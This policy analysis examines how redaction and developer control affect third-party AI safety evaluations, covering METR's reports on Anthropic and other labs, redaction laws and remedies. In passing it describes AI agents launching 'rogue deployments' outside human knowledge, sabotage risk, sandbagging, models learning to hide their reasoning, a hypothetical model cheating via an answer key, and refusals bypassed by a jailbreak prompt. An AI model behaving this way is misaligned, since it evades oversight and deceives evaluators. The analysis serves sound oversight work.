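A restricted annex is part of a report that only named or security-cleared readers receive. It lets authors publish the main text without waiting for agreement on the most sensitive details. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, had a classified annex that, according to the public text, dealt with further sensitive issues, including countering adversaries' use of AI. The public text also told the US AI Safety Institute to try, within 180 days, to test at least two leading models before their release. Outsiders could check whether the institute had done that, but not whether agencies had followed the annex or whether the annex qualified any of the public instructions.

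A trusted reader can also read the full version and tell the public whether the missing parts matter. The public then has to rely on the reader's judgement instead of evidence, so the value of this approach depends on whether the reader is competent, independent and allowed to complain.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, combined several of these methods. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The process had five steps:

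1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could ask for facts to be removed or made anonymous.
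4. METR wrote the public report.
5. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date.

The companies therefore controlled the release of their own secrets but had no right to approve the public report. A company that disliked METR's overall conclusion could have withheld some of the evidence for it, but couldn't have deleted the conclusion. METR made small corrections and added some information after the companies commented on the courtesy draft. OpenAI's publication clause, by contrast, requires approval for everything a tester publishes.

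A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships. There is no sign that a fifth company took part and left, but readers would not know if one had. Suppose METR had started with five companies, each with an independent 30% chance of an embarrassing result, and every company with such a result left. The chance that at least one would leave is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, and the published report would cover only companies without embarrassing results. The companies that stayed in the actual report were evidently willing to accept some bad news, since METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

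METR states in a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing else "that was important to our conclusions". Readers of a redacted report mostly worry that the missing passages contained the bad news. In this case, someone outside the companies had seen those passages and thought the conclusions didn't depend on them.

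But the statement doesn't specify how many facts the companies removed, which companies removed them or what they were about. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the text doesn't mark where. A reader who disagrees with METR about which evidence is important can't tell whether they would also disagree about the cuts.

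The statement also applies only to the questions METR was trying to answer. An official who wanted to know which of the four companies monitored its agents best might have found the missing details very important. And a company can only redact what METR has received, so if a company never mentioned an incident, METR could truthfully report that nothing important about it had been redacted.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

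More is public about individual cuts to Anthropic's own risk reports. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of two reports and let it comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged them by four criteria: how much they covered, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

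In the first report, from October 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the redactions relatively small but doesn't count them. Anthropic removed technical details of how it filtered training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed and how far its internal research had progressed. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR accepted both reasons. Anthropic also marked every cut where it occurred, which METR thought was valuable because it assured readers that the rest of the text was intact.

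Only one group of these redactions mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic had removed evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that the details should stay private but recommended summarising them. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computing power that would have been needed to get the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, although METR had not been able to verify the estimate directly.

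METR learned more from asking questions than from comparing the two texts. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Checking only the redactions would probably not have revealed the mistake, because it wasn't in a missing passage.

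Anthropic removed five passages from its report on Claude Opus 4.6 and marked each with a footnote, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of them and public safety for the other. METR read the removed passages and had small corrections. It found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the safety redaction "public safety and operational security". It thought that Anthropic could have published some of one passage with little downside, but that none of the five would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

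The count of five covers only cuts from the draft. METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and did not assess whether the answers should have been in the report. It marked some of its criticisms as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that Anthropic's answers satisfied METR but not always what they were. The review made other answers public. For example, Anthropic told METR that it had scanned its training tasks for any that might encourage power-seeking, but that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. A basic check by staff suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

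Anthropic reviewed METR's text in turn, and could redact sensitive information or, during this pilot, veto publication. METR rephrased one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of the previous model. METR was free to disclose this change, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. It wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

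A report can also keep most of its evidence private without redacting anything. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey.

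Anthropic reported that no survey participant thought Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which was roughly being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR discovered that one of the 16 participants had never directly answered the question, and objected in its summary that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also saw that the lowest possible answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence, such as the model's months of public use. It considered the evidence in the report inadequate, even though nothing in this part of the report was redacted.

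In August 2026 Anthropic tried using its own model, Mythos 5, as a trusted reader. It gave the model internal documents and asked it to assess the honesty of the latest risk report. The model's review described the report as mostly candid, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article. But it described one section as more reassuring than the full record justified, and said that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

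The review is some evidence that the omission mattered, because a company wouldn't normally invent such a complaint about itself. It is weak evidence that nothing else was wrong, because Anthropic had trained the reader and given it the documents. The incident also stayed secret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so. METR later reviewed two sections of the August report, in October and November.

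### When most of the evidence is missing

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report's redaction summary is very different from the one in May. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

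Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had redacted "a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons could be true, but outsiders can't easily test the safety reason, because Anthropic would want to keep the same information from its competitors even if publishing it posed no safety risk.

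Despite the redactions, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The range expresses METR's uncertainty and doesn't hide a more precise figure. Authors should make this clear whenever a report also contains redactions. The redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

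METR's assurance is weaker evidence here than it was for the Opus 4.6 report, where the task was to check whether five passages contradicted a conclusion, which is fairly simple. In November, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team had some disagreements, so another careful reader of the same documents could have told the public something different. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges the report is not transparent about the evidence. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

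### Redaction rules in law

Some developers now have legal duties when they redact their own safety documents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them for general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
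| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the full version | No agency as a matter of routine | No agency as a matter of routine | The EU's AI Office |
| Grounds for removal from the public version | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Justification owed to readers | The character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the secret allows | The same | None for individual removals |
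| How long the developer must keep the original | Five years | Five years | Ten years after the model goes on the market, for earlier versions of its technical documentation |

SB 53 lets developers of the largest models remove passages from the documents they have to publish, such as the transparency report for a new model, but only on certain grounds. Commercial sensitivity alone isn't one of them. A developer that wants to remove a passage because competitors would find it useful has to treat it as a trade secret, though this is a broad category. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but they don't have to send it the unredacted versions of their public reports. They must keep the originals for five years in case the state's attorney general brings a case and asks for them.

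New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have given officials more access. A developer would have had to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as it offered the model, plus five years. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have asked to read it, with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act follows California's approach.

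The European system gives regulators more information than the public. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and officials must keep it confidential. Signatories to the EU's code of practice whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning potential harm on a large scale, also send the office a report on each model's risks. They can redact that report only where national-security law requires it. They publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but don't have to mark what they have left out. Readers may therefore be unable to tell where material is missing, though officials can compare the summary with the full report.

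The two American laws do not cover cuts a developer makes to an outside evaluator's report. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to explain the redactions in METR's November assessment. Readers know about the redactions because METR's agreement allowed it to disclose them.

### The invented intrusion test, redacted twice

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has written this passage:

> We ran the developer's unreleased model, Heron 3, ten times against a simulated company network, with a two-hour limit and no human help. It completed the intrusion in 4 runs. In 1 of the 4, it found the answer key and used that instead of breaking in. In the other 3, it exploited an unrepaired flaw in the BackVault software. We got past its refusals with the prompt in Appendix B. We conclude that the model can complete this kind of intrusion, though not reliably.

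The developer wants to keep the model's name secret until launch. The maker of BackVault needs time to write a patch, and the prompt would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. The evaluator could publish this version:

> We ran an unreleased model (name removed until its release, at the developer's request) ten times against a simulated company network, with a two-hour limit and no human help. It completed the intrusion in 4 runs. In 1 of the 4, it found the answer key and used that instead of breaking in. In the other 3, it exploited a flaw in a widely used program (name removed for public safety until the maker issues a patch). We got past its refusals with a prompt of about 200 words (removed for public safety, but the developer and the UK AI Security Institute have it). We conclude that the model can complete this kind of intrusion, though not reliably.

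An attacker gets neither the flaw nor the prompt. A reader can still see that the model legitimately broke in three times, not four, and that it needed a special prompt. They can judge whether 3 of 10 supports "not reliably". They also know why each detail is missing, who has the prompt, and when to expect the two names.

The evaluator could also publish a shorter version:

> We tested a model against a simulated company network. It completed the intrusion in fewer than half of its runs. (Passage removed.) We conclude that the model can complete this kind of intrusion, though not reliably.

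Everything in this version is true, but "fewer than half" could mean 1 run in 100 or 49 in 100. The version also leaves out the time limit, the special prompt and the answer key, none of which would have helped an attacker. The extra cuts protect only an evaluator who ran too few tests or a developer whose model cheated.

A redaction summary statement might not reveal the problem. A trusted reader who compared the short version with the original could honestly report that the missing text didn't change the conclusion, because the model succeeded unreliably whether the right score was 3 or 4. To catch the problem, the reader would have to ask whether the public could still check the conclusion from the remaining text.

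## What does discretion gain in access and cost in credibility?

Developers let outside testers see unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal records because they expect the testers to keep most of it private. Readers therefore get less evidence for whatever the testers publish. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the testers learn from the extra access and how often their promise of discretion changes the published result.

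### What private testing has found

The best evidence for discretion dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the US and UK government institutes had found in private tests of their products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The US centre had early access, so its staff understood the system's architecture before they attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws, which they at first thought attackers couldn't exploit. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

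The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, model variants that answer harmful requests, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. Real attackers would not have had this help, so they might never have found some of the weaknesses.

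Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers also received design documents, records of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. One of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

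The companies chose what to include in these accounts. Their government partners support the main claims, but had their own reasons to present the work as a success. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and says the work required in-depth access. NIST (2025) also credited the testing with concrete security improvements. Outsiders still can't measure how much safer the products became.

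Private access can also change how testers interpret a score. OpenAI has let several outside organisations read its models' raw reasoning, which can reveal "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the invented intrusion test, a tester who saw only the model's actions might conclude from a score of 0 out of 10 that the model lacked the ability, when it hadn't tried.

This is a strong case for giving testers access and keeping their findings private for a while, but a weaker one for letting developers control the conclusions. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and the public heard about them roughly two months after the test. Nothing in either company's account suggests that the repairs depended on a right to approve reports, and a developer wants to know about flaws in its product whoever controls publication.

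Developers might still refuse access to testers who insist on editorial freedom. METR's experience is some evidence against this, though it comes from only one pilot. METR says the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluators had received.

### What readers gain from openness

Readers can trust a result more when another team has repeated it. Replication is particularly important for AI because small changes in a test can change the outcome. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, added that tests of whole systems or groups of agents have more sources of variation than tests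 of a single model.

Suppose a second team repeats the invented intrusion test and also gets 4 out of 10. The combined result, 8 out of 20, narrows the 95% confidence interval modestly, from 17–69% to 22–61%. A score of 0 or 9 would be more useful, because both teams would then have to look for the difference in their methods. They could do this only if the first team had published its method or shared it privately.

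Openness also gives people other than the developer a chance to act. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to repair the weaknesses they described in 2025. But if a test suggests that a company should delay a profitable product, the company has a reason to do nothing, and a tester who has promised silence can't alert the company's customers or a legislator. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a developer could cite a favourable private review against critics who aren't allowed to read it.

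Finally, an evaluator with a firm duty to publish is harder to pressure. A company's request for gentler wording can succeed only if someone has the discretion to agree. Similarly, officials need legal authority to pause a government body's reports, as they reportedly did in the United States in June 2026.

Government testers haven't agreed on what to disclose. UK AISI summarises a Canadian argument for combining maximum transparency with selective disclosure. But what to share is still an open question in UK AISI's notes on a discussion among government institutes and other evaluators, though an easier one when the capability isn't worrying.

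### How softened and missing reports mislead

Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous in some specific way, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the results would be:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Clean | 4 | 72 | 76 |

If the evaluator publishes every result honestly, a model with a clean report has about a 5% chance of being dangerous (4 in 76), and a flagged model has about a 67% chance (16 in 24).

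Now suppose that developers persuade the evaluator to soften half of the adverse reports until they read like clean ones. That is 12 reports, 8 of them on dangerous models. Readers now see 88 seemingly clean reports, 12 of them on dangerous models, so the chance that a model with such a report is dangerous rises to about 14%. Developers of safe models lose too, because readers can't distinguish their clean reports from the softened ones, so they should want rules that stop competitors from getting their reports softened.

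If developers block the same 12 reports instead, the published clean reports are still reliable, with a 5% chance of danger. A reader who knows that a test took place can also learn from a missing report, since all the blocked reports had adverse findings and the chance of danger is about 67%.

But a reader who never knew about the test learns almost nothing. If another 900 models are untested and 20% of them are also dangerous, then 912 models have no report, and 188 of those are dangerous. That is about 21%, almost the same as before any testing, and the reader can't tell which 12 models had their reports blocked.

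A missing report is also less informative if some tests go unfinished for innocent reasons. If staffing or technical problems stop one test in ten, and developers block half of the adverse reports from the rest, a known test with no report implies a 44% chance of danger instead of 67%. Evaluators should therefore be free to say whether they ran out of time or the developer withdrew.

METR's pilot let companies withdraw without disclosure, so readers couldn't tell whether an absent company had withdrawn or never joined. Naming the companies at the start would solve this, although some might then decline to take part. A compromise would be to publish how many companies started and how many finished. Reporting that four of five finished, for example, would not directly identify any company, but readers would know that the results may leave out the worst case.

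The same numbers show why refusing all confidential access isn't always better. If an evaluator uses only the public version of each model and catches 40% of the dangerous ones instead of 80%, it misses 12 of the 20. Even if it reports honestly, a model it clears still has a 14% chance of being dangerous, about the same as one cleared in the softened reports from the evaluator with better access. On these figures, the evaluator with private access produces more reliable clean reports unless it softens more than about 55% of its adverse findings. It also gives developers twice as many correct warnings in private. But readers can't observe how often an evaluator softens its findings.

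### What METR admits about its working relationships

METR says its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies, and that this affected both the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller judgements. It offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety, although a customer or regulator might have found those comparisons the most useful part of the report.

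METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. A reader who commented on the report's summary took this to mean that METR had held back such claims to preserve its relationships. METR does mention the omissions while describing how those relationships affected the work, but it says it left the claims out because they were weak and marginal.

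METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. The companies' lack of a veto and METR's assurance about the redactions seem a reasonable defence of the main finding, but they are less reassuring about the report's overall impression. An evaluator who requires strong evidence for criticism should require equally strong evidence for praise. If an evaluator has five favourable and five unfavourable observations, all equally shaky, and drops four of the unfavourable ones, every remaining sentence may be accurate, but the favourable observations will outnumber the unfavourable by five to one.

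METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to evaluators and to the public. An evaluator could then cite the standard to insist on a disclosure, without using up the company's goodwill each time. NPR reports that evaluators currently have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

### Sponsorship in medical research

There seems to be no good estimate of how often AI developers' influence changes an evaluator's findings. Medicine has much more evidence on a similar problem, because companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and devices.

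In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which compares industry-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. It covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a risk ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally common in both groups.

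| Outcome | Risk ratio for industry-sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

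If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The figure for harms is compatible with no difference.

The industry-sponsored studies looked at least as rigorous as the others. Cochrane found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report, and the industry studies were better at blinding (concealing who received which treatment). A reviewer who checked only these features would not have found the source of the bias. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question and presents the conclusions. In the invented intrusion test, a developer might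 prefer the question "Can the model break in without help?" to "Can it help a novice break in?", and the evaluator could answer the first question correctly but miss the larger risk.

The lower agreement between results and conclusions is also relevant to AI reports. Readers can notice an overly generous conclusion if the report includes the figures behind it, but redaction often removes those figures and leaves the conclusion in place.

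The Cochrane review supports the point that a sponsor's influence can appear in the results without leaving an obvious defect in the methods, but its ratio of 1.27 can't be applied to AI. Its search for papers ended in 2015, and its figures come from studies of medical treatments. Drug companies also often run their own trials, while METR designs its own tests and takes no money from AI developers, though it needs their permission to test unreleased models.

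### Substitutes for full openness

Evaluators can recover some credibility without publishing everything. The simplest way is an independence note, in which the evaluator states who paid, what access it had and who could change the text. Suppose readers think an evaluator is equally likely to be honest or to soften half of its adverse findings. In the numerical example, they should put the chance of danger after a clean report at about 10%. If a truthful note shows which kind of evaluator it is, they can revise this to 5% for an honest one or 14% for one that softens findings. The note doesn't prevent softening, but it lets readers judge how much to trust the report.

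A test is harder to hide if it was announced in advance. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that auditors commit to publishing their results when the model launches. In the example, this kind of commitment would make silence a warning, raising the chance of danger given silence from an uninformative 21% to about 67%. If the model's existence is a secret, a third party could keep the announcement sealed until launch day.

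Medicine did something similar when it required researchers to register studies. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors of an earlier version of the Cochrane review, cautioned that bias could remain in a study's design, choice of subjects and data analysis. An AI evaluator should therefore register a test's main question and rule for success, as well as its existence. Otherwise the evaluator could run the intrusion test with a two-hour limit, dislike the result and report only the runs that finished within one hour.

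A contractual right to publish deals with blocked reports more directly, but a developer can still refuse to sign or decline to invite the evaluator next time. It also matters who pays for evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes splitting the cost among companies, governments and donors, so that no evaluator depends on a single funder. Either plan would make it harder for a developer to punish a bad report by withholding money, though the developer could still deny the evaluator access to its next model.

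A second evaluator helps most if it is independent of the first as well as of the developer. Suppose both evaluators use the test in the example and soften half of their adverse findings. If they err and soften findings independently of each other, the chance of danger is 14% after one clean report and 9% after two. But if a developer that gets one report softened always gets the other softened too, the second clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%.

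The same concern applies to evaluators with close ties to each other. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that a METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Two groups with overlapping staff and funders may make the same mistakes, though this tie doesn't show that either organisation changed a finding. A better second evaluator might be a university team that tests the public model without signing any agreement.

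Developers could also rotate evaluators, which can reduce the bias that comes from familiarity, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). But rotation interrupts sustained collaboration, which Anthropic found let testers uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. A developer could keep one experienced team and rotate a smaller second team that checks its work.

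When the evidence must stay secret, a reviewer with security clearance or the developer's permission could compare the public report with the private findings. If the reviewer caught three-quarters of the softened reports in the example, the chance of danger after a clean report would fall from 14% to about 8%. The reviewer would need permission to complain publicly and access to the original records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a third party could hold the evaluator's notes, and warns that too much developer control over notes and records could damage an assessment's credibility.

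Delaying publication is often the best alternative when the danger comes from a fixable weakness. The cases from 2025 needed secrecy until the repairs were ready. A contract can provide for this by setting a fixed publication date and allowing a short extension if necessary. The delay should be the same for clean and adverse reports. If an evaluator published clean results on launch day and held adverse ones for 90 days, anyone who knew about the test could infer the bad news from the missing report. Attackers would then know which model to examine while its users still had no details.

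### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has written *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* as a standard for this kind of work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. METR staff contributed to the standard, which METR describes as covering independence, access and transparency.

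It is unclear who has formally adopted AEF-1. Bak-Coleman counts twelve organisations in the Forum, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* advertised a launch event with speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and other groups. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. But speaking at the launch or signing the letter does not amount to adopting the standard.

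The letter asks that evaluators keep full editorial control over what they publish, and that companies encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. An evaluator who gave a developer the right to approve the whole report would not meet the first condition.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether an evaluator was following AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used the standard in a study of evaluation projects, but the contracts were secret, so the study relied on public documents to assess access and independence. Evaluators who claim to meet the standard could help by publishing the relevant clauses of their contracts, if the developer lets them.

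In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the standard itself is too weak. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He illustrates the gaps with a hypothetical company founder who gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The sister's company then offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating it.

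The Forum could close most of these gaps by rewriting the rules, such as by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and wait a year before accepting them. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator with no shares, job offer or payment from the developer may still want an invitation to test the next model. A developer could reduce this pressure by committing to several rounds of access before the first test begins, with no right to cancel because of an unfavourable report.
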